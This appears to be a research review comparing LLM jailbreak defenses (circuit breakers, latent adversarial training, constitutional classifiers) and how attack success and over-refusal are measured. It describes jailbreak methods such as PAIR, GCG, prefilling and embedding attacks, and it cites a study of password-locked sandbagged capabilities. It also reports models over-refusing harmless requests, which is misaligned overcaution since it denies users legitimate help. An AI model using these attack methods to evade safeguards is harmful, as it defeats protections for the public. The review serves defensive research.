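# Circuit breakers, latent adversarial training and constitutional classifiers: do they resist jailbreaks without refusing more harmless requests?

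## What is claimed, and the two error rates behind it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that offer one as a chat assistant give it refusal training, which teaches it to decline certain requests, such as those for weapon instructions or help with fraud. In a common form of this training, developers take a harmful request and adjust the model to make a refusal more likely and a harmful answer less likely. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets it to give the harmful answer anyway.

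Jailbreaks work because refusal training leaves most of the model's abilities in place. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue from earlier research that fine-tuning largely suppresses an unwanted ability without removing it. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with refusal training, complied with 12.4% of the harmful requests in a standard test set when testers simply asked, and with 84.9% when testers could also write the opening words of its reply.

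Between 2024 and 2026, researchers proposed three kinds of defense that, by their own measurements, make jailbreaks succeed much less often and add few refusals of harmless requests. Circuit breakers reroute the internal activations that lead to harmful output. Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave well while an adversary perturbs its internal activations. Constitutional classifiers screen a model's inputs and outputs. Judging any of these defenses requires measuring two error rates together, how often jailbreaks succeed and how often the model refuses harmless requests, and much of the dispute is about how people measured them.

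### Two ways of being wrong

A defended model can err by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one, which is called over-refusal. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) traces many over-refusals to superficial cues such as safety-related keywords. A model might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a frozen process because the question contains the word "kill".

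The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain harmful content. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defenses, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe the measurement in two steps. The attacker crafts a prompt, then a judge compares the response with the harmful objective and returns true or false. Because judges differ, a 5% success rate under one and a 5% rate under another can describe quite different defenses. Sheshadri and colleagues checked their automated grader's verdicts by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it marked as successful may have failed. For the bounty program that tested constitutional classifiers, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as high for relevant detail as an unrestricted model's answer.

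The benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests in a given set that the system refuses or blocks, so it depends heavily on the set. WildChat is a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and researchers use it to estimate how often ordinary users will meet a refusal. *OR-Bench* (2024) instead uses 80,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, with a harder subset of 1,000. It also includes 600 toxic prompts, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

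The two sorts of test can give very different results, so a benign refusal rate means little without the name of its test set. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defenses on diffusion language models, which fill in many words at once, whereas most models write one word after another. Two of the older defenses in the comparison refused fewer than 1% of ordinary questions in reasoning, mathematics and coding. On XSTest, a smaller set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, the same two defenses had refusal rates 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points higher than the undefended model's.

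### An invented example

Suppose a filter scores every request for how harmful it looks, and the service refuses everything above some threshold. The numbers here are invented. Harmless requests score 0 on average and attacks score 2. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the two groups overlap. The example also assumes that every attack that gets past the filter succeeds.

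With the threshold at 1.645, the service refuses 5% of harmless requests and lets 36% of attacks through. If the operator lowers the threshold to 1.0, attack success drops to 16%, but the benign refusal rate triples, also to 16%. The filter is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, though it would look better if only attack success were reported.

| Invented case | Average attack score | Threshold | Benign refusal rate | Attack success rate |
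|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 2 | 1.645 | 5% | 36% |
| Same filter, lower threshold | 2 | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| Better filter | 3 | 1.645 | 5% | 9% |
| Attacker who adapts to the filter | 1 | 1.645 | 5% | 74% |

Each threshold gives one pair of error rates. The pair at which an operator actually runs the defense is its operating point. The trade-off curve joins up all the available pairs: for each benign refusal rate, it gives the lowest attack success rate the defense can reach. With bell curves like these the curve has a formula,

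attack success = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − b) − d),

where b is the benign refusal rate, d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Choosing a threshold sets b. Only a better detector raises d.

Suppose the developers build one, and attacks now score 3 on average. At the old threshold, the service still refuses 5% of harmless requests, but only 9% of attacks succeed. Fewer attacks now succeed at any given rate of refusing harmless requests. The original filter could also have reached 9%, but only by refusing about 26% of harmless requests.

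Then an attacker studies the filter and finds wordings that lower the average attack score to 1, which raises attack success to 74%. The benign refusal rate stays at 5% because harmless requests have not changed, so an operator who watches only that rate will not notice. Lowering the threshold enough to bring attack success back to 9% would now mean refusing about 64% of harmless requests.

The formula also shows how hard it is to block attacks at a very low refusal rate. If the service may refuse only 0.05% of harmless requests, the threshold must be about 3.3, and even the better filter would let 61% of attacks through. Letting only 5% through at that threshold would require an average attack score of about 4.9. The tradeoff is probably easier on real traffic, since most of what people type to a chatbot is far from any forbidden subject and its scores need not follow a bell curve.

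### The dial in real systems

A classifier has an explicit threshold that its developers set. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. Those limits included at most 0.5 percentage points of added refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations and at most 5 points on OR-Bench. An earlier prototype, which they had tuned for robustness, refused about 44% of traffic.

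A fine-tuned model has no refusal threshold that anyone can read off, but experiments suggest that something inside it works like an adjustable one. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on prompts it ought to decline and on harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and adding a multiple of that direction while the model writes makes it refuse more. They did this for 11 categories of prompt, from hate speech to incomplete requests. Although the 11 directions differed considerably, they had nearly the same effect. Adding larger multiples of any of them increased refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, until both came close to saturation. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that a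 single dimension is enough to control safety refusals, though not refusals in general.

A defense could cut attack success without getting any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones if its training pushed the model along such a direction. This doesn't show that any of the three defenses works that way, because adding one vector is a much blunter intervention than retraining.

Published comparisons often leave the question open because they give only one operating point per defense. *TERM* (2026), for instance, plots each defense as a single dot, with its average success at blocking attacks on one axis and its over-refusal rate on the other. A defense that does better on both measures is clearly better on those prompts. If one defense blocks more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests, the two dots cannot show whether it offers a better tradeoff or is just set to be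 stricter.

### Adaptive attacks and universal jailbreaks

An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defense it faces. The usual alternative is a static test, in which developers run a fixed list of known jailbreaks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that only adaptive attacks give much evidence of robustness. They assume, as computer security researchers have long done, that the attacker knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power. They add that no experiment can prove a defense robust, only that an honest attempt to break it failed.

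Attackers also differ in access. Some can only send prompts and read replies, while white-box attackers have the model's weights and can compute how each change to the prompt shifts the model's internal state. In the harshest tests, white-box attackers also have the detector. An attack success rate means little unless we know what access the attacker had and how much effort the attack took.

The attack success rate is also an average over attempts, which may be the wrong measure for the gravest misuse. Sharma and colleagues worry about a non-expert who wants help with a long technical process, such as making a chemical weapon. That person needs detailed answers to nearly every question along the way and cannot check them. Sharma and colleagues therefore focus on the universal jailbreak, one strategy that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a domain.

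The two measures can differ widely, as the invented filter shows. At a 9% success rate, an attacker who makes 25 independent attempts at a single question has about a 90% chance of getting at least one answer. If success on each question were an independent 9% chance, a single pass through ten questions would have less than a one in ten billion chance of succeeding on all ten. Real attempts are not independent, because someone who finds a wording that works will use it again on the next question. In a universal jailbreak, it keeps working. A defense can therefore let individual attacks through fairly often and still stop universal jailbreaks, or have a low average success rate against a list of known attacks and fail against one new strategy.

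### The claims and the replies

None of the developers claims that protection has no drawbacks. Zou and colleagues say that circuit breakers prevent harmful output "without sacrificing utility", which they measure by scores on tests of skill and knowledge. Those scores fell by less than 1%. The researchers also report in their appendix that refusals of harmless WildChat requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for one model and from 2.2% to 6.2% for the other. Both statements can be true, since a model can stay as good at mathematics and still refuse more harmless requests.

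Latent adversarial training is claimed to have "minimal side effects". Sheshadri and colleagues report that compliance with benign requests fell from 97.6% to 96.2% on one model and from 100% to 99.8% on another. They say they aim to improve the frontier between ordinary performance and robustness, which is close to what a trade-off curve measures.

Sharma and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, claim "an absolute 0.38% increase in production-traffic refusals". That is 0.38 percentage points, or about 38 more refusals in every 10,000 conversations. The sample was 5,000 conversations, so the increase amounts to about 19 refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic for the successor system.

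Sceptics have two replies. One is that the defense merely refuses more. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, posted on the forum LessWrong days after the circuit-breaker models were released, reports that refusals on a set of OR-Bench prompts rose from 4% to 38.5%. A commenter on the post calls a higher false positive rate the easiest way to catch more attacks: "just make the model more jumpy and afraid of responding". The operator in the invented example does this by lowering the threshold to 1.0.

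The other reply is that the developers tested their own defense with attacks that were too weak. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success near zero, and their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The 12 include circuit breakers but not latent adversarial training or constitutional classifiers, so the result is only a reason to be suspicious of those two. This objection would apply even to a defense that refused no harmless requests, so measuring over-refusal more carefully does not answer it.

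A middle position between the developers and the sceptics is that the gain is real but limited. In one version, a defense can only make a determined attacker work harder. A commenter under *Breaking Circuit Breakers* asked how much harder, and would have counted a fourfold increase in the runs needed per success as a very strong result against one well-known automated attack. Cunningham and colleagues concede that no defense is perfectly robust, and report how many serious vulnerabilities testers found per thousand queries and how many hours it took to find them. Even Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

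The other version limits the subject matter. Anthropic's classifiers guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or in one experiment chemical weapons alone, and few ordinary conversations involve these subjects. Sharma and colleagues note that the rise in refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions. A refusal rate averaged over all traffic is low partly because most users never ask about chemistry, and it cannot show how often the same method would refuse harmless requests if the forbidden list also covered fraud, harassment and computer crime.

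## The case for circuit breakers

An attacker can word a harmful request in many ways, but a model that writes instructions for a weapon must represent those instructions internally, whatever the prompt. Zou and colleagues base circuit breakers on this idea. They argue that if many attacks lead to the same harmful internal states, developers can block those states without having to anticipate each attack.

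Zou and colleagues aim to remove a model's ability to produce harmful output, and they contrast this with three older approaches. Refusal training teaches a model to enter a refusing state when it receives a harmful request, but the harmful states remain, and an attacker who gets past the refusal can still reach them. Adversarial training, which fine-tunes a model against particular attacks, often fails against attacks it did not cover and tends to make the model less capable. Filters keep harmful requests from reaching the model, but the model could still answer them.

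Their argument also depends on the fact that a chat model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an attacker has to keep the model complying through the whole answer. A circuit breaker can interrupt the answer at any token, even well after the model has agreed to help, whereas a filter that reads only the prompt has one chance to catch the attack.

Instead of listing attacks, the developers have to supply examples of the harmful content itself, which is probably easier. Their own experiments suggest that protection often does not extend to kinds of harm missing from those examples.

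### How rerouting works

The circuit-breaker technique, representation rerouting, fine-tunes a model so that its representations of harmful text no longer resemble the original ones, while its other representations stay the same. A representation is the vector of activations at a given token and layer, and layers are the successive stages of the model's computation.

The training needs two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests with harmful answers. Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write them in many categories, then discarded any that closely matched the requests they would later use for testing. The retain set contains text on which the model should keep its original behavior, in this case ordinary conversations from a dataset called UltraChat and the harmless prompts from XSTest.

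Llama-3 needed changes to the training data because it already refuses most harmful requests. Such requests tend to put it into a refusing state, not the state the researchers want to break. They therefore removed the request from some examples and kept only the harmful answer. They also added refusals to the retain set so that training would preserve Llama-3's existing refusals.

Training then compares two copies of the model. One stays frozen. The other gets low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added alongside the model's own weights. The adapters sit in all the linear layers from layer 0 to layer 20, and the comparison happens at layers 10 and 20. At each step both copies read the same text. Let h be the frozen copy's representation and h′ the adapted copy's. For text from the circuit breaker set,

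rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′)).

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Taking the larger of zero and a number is the function known as ReLU. If h is (3, 4), an unchanged h′ has a loss of 1, and an h′ of (4, −3), which is perpendicular, has a loss of 0. Turning h′ all the way round to (−3, −4) earns nothing more, so training stops pushing once the new representation has nothing in common with the old one's direction. For text from the retain set,

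retain loss = ‖h − h′‖₂,

the straight-line distance between the two vectors. The same move from (3, 4) to (4, −3) would have a retain loss of about 7.1. Distance also registers a change in a vector's length, which the cosine ignores.

The total loss is a weighted sum whose weights change during training:

total loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss,

where t is the current step, T is the number of steps (150 for both models) and α is 10 for Llama-3 and 5 for Mistral. For Llama-3, the rerouting weight therefore starts near 10 and the retain weight near 0. Halfway through they are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the last step both are 5. Training first breaks the harmful representations with little regard for anything else and then puts more and more effort into keeping the ordinary ones in place. The two losses are on different scales, so equal weights at the end need not mean equal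 influence. The whole procedure takes 20 minutes on one data-center GPU, and the finished model needs no separate filter to run beside it.

The rerouting loss pushes harmful representations away from those of the original model but doesn't specify what they should become. A model whose circuit breaker triggers therefore often produces gibberish where an ordinary model would politely refuse. Zou and colleagues examined this by supplying the opening words of a harmful answer and comparing the representations of the original and modified models token by token. In Llama-3, the representations began to diverge at layer 10 while the model was still reading the supplied words. In one test on Mistral with a disguised keyword, the model started to answer and then switched to meaningless text, which the researchers describe as common under attack. They suggest that an operator could detect the change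 in the representations, stop the output and show the user a proper message.

### Results under attack

The main tests used HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests and attacks. A classifier graded the answers, and the researchers checked its grades by hand. They tested each model under ten conditions, including one with no attack. The table gives results for six conditions, the average over all ten, two measures of ability and the benign refusal rate. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. GCG uses the model's weights to search for text to add to the prompt. The input embedding attack adjusts the numbers that represent words inside the model, which ordinary users can't do.

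| Test | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Mistral-7B, adversarial training | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 12.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 77.4% | 6.8% | 14.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 59.9% | 18.7% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 7.8% | 44.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
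| Reply opened by the attacker | 95.0% | 4.9% | 46.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Input embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 46.3% | 80.4% | 9.6% | 7.9% |
| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7% | 9.8% | 31.7% | 38.1% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 6.00 | 8.05 | 8.00 | 8.21 |
| Open LLM average | 65.4 | 65.4 | 61.2 | 68.8 | 68.3 | 71.9 |
| WildChat refusals | 2.0% | 3.4% | 10.6% | 2.2% | 6.2% | not given |

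Average attack success fell by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama-3, even though the researchers had trained on none of these attacks. This is the best evidence for their central idea, because a defense that had only learned to block particular wordings should do poorly against new ones.

The averages depend on which attacks they include. About two thirds of undefended Llama-3's average comes from three attacks that need more than a text prompt: writing the start of the model's reply, adjusting the input embeddings, and altering its activations directly. On the other seven conditions, circuit breakers still reduce the average greatly, from 17.8% to 2.4% on Llama-3 and from 72.4% to 10.1% on Mistral. However, an attacker who has a choice of methods will use the best one, and PAIR still succeeds nearly a quarter of the time on Mistral with circuit breakers. In the published conference version,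 Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they give no error bars.

The adversarially trained Mistral model, R2D2, was trained against GCG. It does slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG and translated requests, but much worse against most other attacks. It also scores clearly lower on tests of ability. But R2D2 was fine-tuned differently from the other Mistral models in the table, so part of that gap may not be due to adversarial training.

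The two ability scores are MT-Bench, which grades conversation, and an average of six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Circuit breakers barely change either score, though some of the six tests changed more than the average. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, Mistral lost 2.2 points and Llama-3 lost 1.8, while Mistral gained 1.2 on school mathematics.

Rerouting also reduced compliance with harmful requests that involved images or software tools. The researchers tested a Mistral-based model that accepts images on 133 harmful pairs of image and text, using images they had optimized against that model. Rerouting cut compliance from 91.0% to 14.3%, whereas compliance was 96.2% when the prompt told the model to avoid harmful answers. They also wrote 100 requests for harmful actions through software tools. When they forced Llama-3 to begin its reply with a tool call, rerouting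 cut compliance from 82% to 14%. Scores on ordinary tasks held up in both settings, but the researchers did not report how often the models refused harmless requests in either.

The last column covers Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B from Gray Swan AI, where several of the researchers worked. Cygnet combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling representations. Its attack success rate was zero in nine of the ten conditions, and it scored higher than the original Llama-3 on both measures of ability. These are the most impressive results in the paper, but Cygnet is also the hardest model to assess because the paper doesn't report how often it refuses harmless requests. Its low attack success rates could come from a better tradeoff between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests, from refusing more readily, or from both.

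### Refusals of harmless requests

Zou and colleagues tested the two plain circuit-breaker models on 500 English requests from WildChat that people had sent to GPT-4, after filtering out toxic ones. Adding circuit breakers raised the number of refusals from 10 to 17 for Mistral and from 11 to 31 for Llama-3. The adversarially trained Mistral refused 53, and Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model included for comparison, refused 103.

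Circuit breakers added 7 refusals per 500 harmless requests on Mistral and 20 on Llama-3. With samples this small, the increase on Mistral could easily be chance, but the one on Llama-3 is hard to explain that way and nearly triples that model's refusal rate. Both increases are modest compared with the drop in attack success, and the increase on Mistral is much smaller than the one from adversarial training.

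The researchers counted refusals by searching the models' replies for typical refusal phrases. That search would miss cases where a circuit breaker fired on a harmless request and produced gibberish, so for the defended models they also counted replies with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns very low probability. This second rule can only raise the defended models' totals, which makes the comparison fairer. It may still miss some useless replies, because text that repeats one phrase over and over can have low perplexity.

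A second problem is that the retain set included XSTest, a test of over-refusal. Training on XSTest teaches a model not to refuse those particular prompts, so a good score from these models is weak evidence that they will answer other harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The WildChat sample adds little evidence on this, since few people asking a chatbot for ordinary help use alarming words. The paper has no other test of refusals on harmless prompts, and independent measurements on harder prompts, including the OR-Bench result already mentioned, are much less favorable.

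### Rerouting against probes at the same refusal rate

One experiment in the paper comes close to comparing trade-off curves. The researchers asked whether they needed to change the model's representations or could just monitor them. On the same two sets of text, they trained harmfulness probes, which are small classifiers that read the activations of an unchanged model. One probe was linear, and the other was a small neural network with two hidden layers. If the probe flagged any token of the answer, the system stopped and gave a refusal.

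The researchers could set the probe's threshold so that the probe refused about the same share of harmless WildChat requests as rerouting did. If one defense then has a lower attack success rate, it stops more attacks while refusing about as many harmless requests.

| Model and defense | WildChat refusals | Average attack success, five conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, undefended | 2.0% | 80.6% |
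| Mistral-7B, linear probe | 3.6% | 19.0% |
| Mistral-7B, neural-network probe | 3.6% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-7B, rerouting | 3.4% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, undefended | 2.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, linear probe | 6.2% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, neural-network probe | 6.2% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, rerouting | 6.2% | 3.1% |

On Llama-3, rerouting let through about a third as many attacks as the linear probe and fewer than half as many as the neural-network probe. On Mistral, rerouting's advantage was smaller, and the neural-network probe did slightly better against hand-written jailbreaks and the embedding attack.

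Zou and colleagues note that the attackers did not know about the probes and did not optimize against them. The probes therefore had an easier test, yet they still performed worse than rerouting on average. Their results probably overstate how well they would resist attackers who targeted them.

The matched comparison leaves out the undefended models because they refuse fewer requests. The bell-curve formula from the invented filter gives a rough estimate of how much this matters, although real attacks need not follow it. If undefended Llama-3 became stricter, but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, until it refused 6.2% of WildChat requests, its attack success would drop from 32.6% to about 18%. Mistral's would drop only from 80.6% to about 74%. By this estimate, extra strictness explains part of the gain on Llama-3 and very little on Mistral. Relying on WildChat is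 again a weakness, because the experiment did not match the defenses on harmless questions about poisons or hacking.

### How the training data shapes the result

The researchers also retrained Llama-3 without the refusal examples in the retain set. This lowered the average success rate over six attacks from 2.5% to 0.6% and the MT-Bench score from 8.0 to 7.7.

This is probably because the refusal examples restrain the training by forcing the adapters to preserve how the model represents a harmful request it is about to decline. Without these examples, the adapters can disrupt more of the representations around a harmful subject, which blocks more attacks but also damages some ordinary conversation. A circuit breaker therefore has something like a threshold, which its developers set before the model runs by choosing the training data. For the published model, they chose one of several possible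 settings, giving up some robustness to keep ability. They did not report WildChat refusals for the alternative.

Removing the examples that contained only a harmful answer raised attack success from 2.5% to 5.8% but barely changed the MT-Bench score (8.1 against 8.0). Those examples seem to make the model more resistant to attacks with little or no loss of general ability.

The choice of loss also mattered. RMU, an earlier method, pushes harmful representations toward one fixed random direction. Training Llama-3 with RMU's loss failed to converge. On Mistral, training converged and 2.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.0% for the cosine loss. But the MT-Bench score fell to 7.1, while the cosine loss kept it at 7.5. The researchers again preferred the cosine loss because it preserved more of the model's ability.

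Another experiment tested how far protection spreads from one subject to another. The researchers sorted the circuit breaker set into six categories of harm, trained a separate Llama-3 on each, and attacked every model in all six. Against the model trained only on chemical and biological examples, 1.6% of attacks succeeded in that category, 59.0% in cybercrime and 73.3% in misinformation. Training on the broadest category, general harm, protected much better in other categories, with attack success between 1.6% and 20.6%. Protection spread more evenly in Mistral.

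Circuit breakers generalize well to new attacks on subjects covered in training, but on Llama-3 they generalize poorly to other subjects, which limits the claim that the method works whatever the attack. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a developer who wanted to block only requests about weapons would want other subjects left alone.

### Later versions, 2025 and 2026

All of these results are from 2024 and were obtained on small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Most later work uses the same idea with a different loss function.

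Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, present RepBend, which moves the representations of harmful prompts away from their old positions and toward one another. This is meant to make the model refuse consistently instead of producing incoherent text. RepBend also penalizes changes in the model's word predictions on safe text. Across eight attacks, the average attack success rate was about 3% for both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with RepBend, compared with 11.7% and 8.0% for the public circuit-breaker versions.

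Their tests also partly check the original numbers. The two public circuit-breaker models each complied with 13.4% of plain HarmBench requests, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported 4.9% and 1.2%. The two groups may have used different selections of requests. Circuit-breaker models can evidently also differ a lot in how many harmless requests they refuse. Yousefpour and colleagues trained their own circuit-breaker Llama-3 on different data. Its attack success rate was close to the public model's (8.6% against 8.0%), but it answered 89% of one set of suspicious-looking harmless prompts, while the public model answered only 52%.

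In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) point out that the original loss compares each harmful representation only with its version from before training, so it doesn't require harmful and harmless representations to end up apart. They replace it with a standard triplet loss, which requires an item to be closer to one reference point than to another by some margin. Their version draws harmful representations toward the average of the new harmful representations and keeps harmless ones away from it. They show that the circuit-breaker loss is a simplified special case of this approach. They also train on harder examples, made by perturbing the model's activations until harmful representations look like harmless ones.

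They report that embedding attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 5% of the time, down from 29%, and present this as an improvement on earlier defenses of the same family. In the original's favor, they note that when one strong attack got a harmful answer out of a circuit-breaker model, the text often began to stutter partway through and was mostly unusable, even though the automated judge had counted it as a success. They call circuit breaking less effective against embedding attacks, citing a 2024 re-evaluation by Schwinn and Geisler.

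Broken output on harmless requests is a more awkward problem for this whole family of methods. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *AnchorRep* that tests which count only refusals miss nonsense answers to harmless questions. They propose counting these answers separately, as a benign garble rate. On OR-Bench prompts, the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B they tested garbled 77% of its replies, and the Mistral version garbled 22%. The triplet-loss method garbled 34% on Mistral. These figures come from researchers proposing a rival method, and the prompts are much harder than WildChat's. But they show why the perplexity rule in the original refusal test mattered so much.

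Their own method pushes a model's representations of harmful prompts away from those of a second, frozen model. Used alone at full strength, this also garbled answers to harmless prompts, so they added several other losses to preserve ordinary behavior and steer the model toward refusing harmful prompts. Attacks developed on a different model then succeeded at most 1.1% of the time on each of the five models they tried. There were no garbled replies, and refusals on OR-Bench rose by at most 7.7 points. Attackers with full access did better, with an embedding attack succeeding 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models.

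*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that rerouting removes the ability to do harm. It describes models that show a certain ability only when given a password. Adding rerouting made the ability much harder to recover without the password, and even fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of it. But taking the rerouting adapter out undid the extra protection, and with the password the model performed almost as well as it ever had, so the ability was still there. This may not matter for a model that people reach only through a company's service, because users cannot remove the adapter. For a model whose weights are public, it is too strong to say that rerouting removes the ability.

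*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) works in the opposite direction from circuit breakers, which move a model away from harmful representations. Its technique looks for safety-related representations that later training has hidden, including in models trained for long reasoning, and moves the model back toward them.

There is still little evidence on newer and larger models. *TraceRouter++* (2026), which proposes another defense, still compares it with circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Wertheizer and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, but these were already old by 2026. Yousefpour and colleagues tried RepBend on Qwen2.5-14B, where compliance with plain HarmBench requests fell from 17.2% to 7.5% and compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts fell from 86.7% to 82.2%. On the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, compliance with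 harmful requests fell from 11.6% to 6.6%, but compliance also fell by 8 percentage points on XSTest's harmless prompts and by 16 points on another harmless set.

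## The case for latent adversarial training

While representation rerouting changes how a model represents harmful text, latent adversarial training targets the model's behavior. An algorithm perturbs the model's activations to push it toward complying with a harmful request, and the developers train the model to refuse anyway.

Adversarial training on prompts has the same structure, but finding a prompt that produces a harmful answer is slow because an algorithm can't adjust words by small amounts. Activations are numbers, so in latent adversarial training the algorithm can calculate which small change would make a harmful answer more likely. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, latent adversarial training needed nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, while R2D2, which searches for prompts throughout training, needed about 6,600 times as much.

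As with circuit breakers, the main argument is that developers can't list every prompt that might bring back a suppressed ability. Activations carry more abstract features than text does. For example, many disguised requests might work by making the model treat them as harmless. Perturbing the activations could produce that state directly, and training against it might cover disguises nobody has thought of. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesize that this helps remove the circuitry behind the unwanted behavior, and say their results support this hypothesis but don't confirm it.

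### How the training works

Let f be the layers before the perturbation and g the layers after it, so that the model's output for a prompt x is g(f(x)). Let y be the desired answer, here a refusal, and δ the perturbation. Training looks for weights that minimize, over all the examples, the sum of

L(g(f(x) + δ), y),

where the loss L is high when the model gives y a low probability. An inner optimization, called the adversary, finds a δ for each example. In the earlier, untargeted version, the adversary makes this same loss as large as possible, so any departure from the refusal will do, including nonsense. Sheshadri and colleagues use a targeted version, in which the adversary steers the model toward a particular harmful answer ỹ. It looks for the δ that minimizes

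L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

In the jailbreak experiments, the model and the adversary have mirror-image losses, both calculated with the perturbation in place:

adversary's loss = −log P(harmful answer) − log(1 − P(refusal))

model's loss = −log P(refusal) − log(1 − P(harmful answer))

The bound ε matters because a large enough perturbation could force almost any output. The adversary stays within it by using projected gradient descent. After each small step to lower its loss, it shrinks δ back to length ε if δ has become longer. With ε = 5, for instance, a perturbation of (6, 8), which has length 10, becomes (3, 4). The researchers perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, each with its own bound, because several layers usually worked better than one. They perturbed only the prompt's tokens, not the answer's.

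A model trained only on these losses could learn to refuse everything, so a further loss, computed without perturbations, preserves its behavior on harmless conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues tried two forms of this loss. For Llama-2, they interleaved ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat, which teaches the model to reproduce that dataset's answers. For Llama-3, they used a KL penalty on differences between the model's next-token probabilities and those of the original model. They suggest that the penalty works better for a capable model, whose own answers may be better than the dataset's.

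### Results on jailbreaks

Language models wrote the training data, which paired each harmful request with a harmful answer and a refusal. The strongest version perturbed both the hidden layers and the input embeddings. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B. AutoPrompt, like GCG, searches for text to add to a prompt, and the many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

| Test | Undefended | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
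|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Reply opened by the attacker (prefilling) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Average of the six | 19.6% | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| Compliance with benign requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| MMLU (knowledge test) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

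The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 48.8% to 6.8%, and that of GCG attacks from 19.7% to 0.9%. But plain refusal training on the same data accounts for about three quarters of the drop in the average success rate. Adding the perturbations removed about 70% of the remaining successes and lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points.

It is unclear how much of this second gain comes from the hidden layers, because the researchers did not test Llama-3 with embedding perturbations alone. In Llama-2, embedding perturbations alone reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks from 27.7% to 4.3% and of GCG attacks from 16.8% to 1.9%. Adding hidden-layer perturbations gave the best average robustness, but there was little room left for improvement.

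The absolute attack success rates also depend on the grader. For undefended Llama-3, the grader used in the table counted 8.9% of PAIR attacks as successes, while HarmBench's grader counted 54.0%. The researchers report similar trends with both graders, so the comparisons between models are more reliable than any single percentage.

In one comparison, models trained with targeted latent adversarial training were about as robust as those trained with the untargeted version, or slightly more so, under most attacks, and much more robust against prefilling and GCG. The targeted version harmed general performance more.

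### A small cost or a gain?

After latent adversarial training, Llama-2-7B's compliance with benign requests was 96.2%. That is 1.4 points below the original model's 97.6%, but 2.6 points above the 93.6% measured after plain refusal training.

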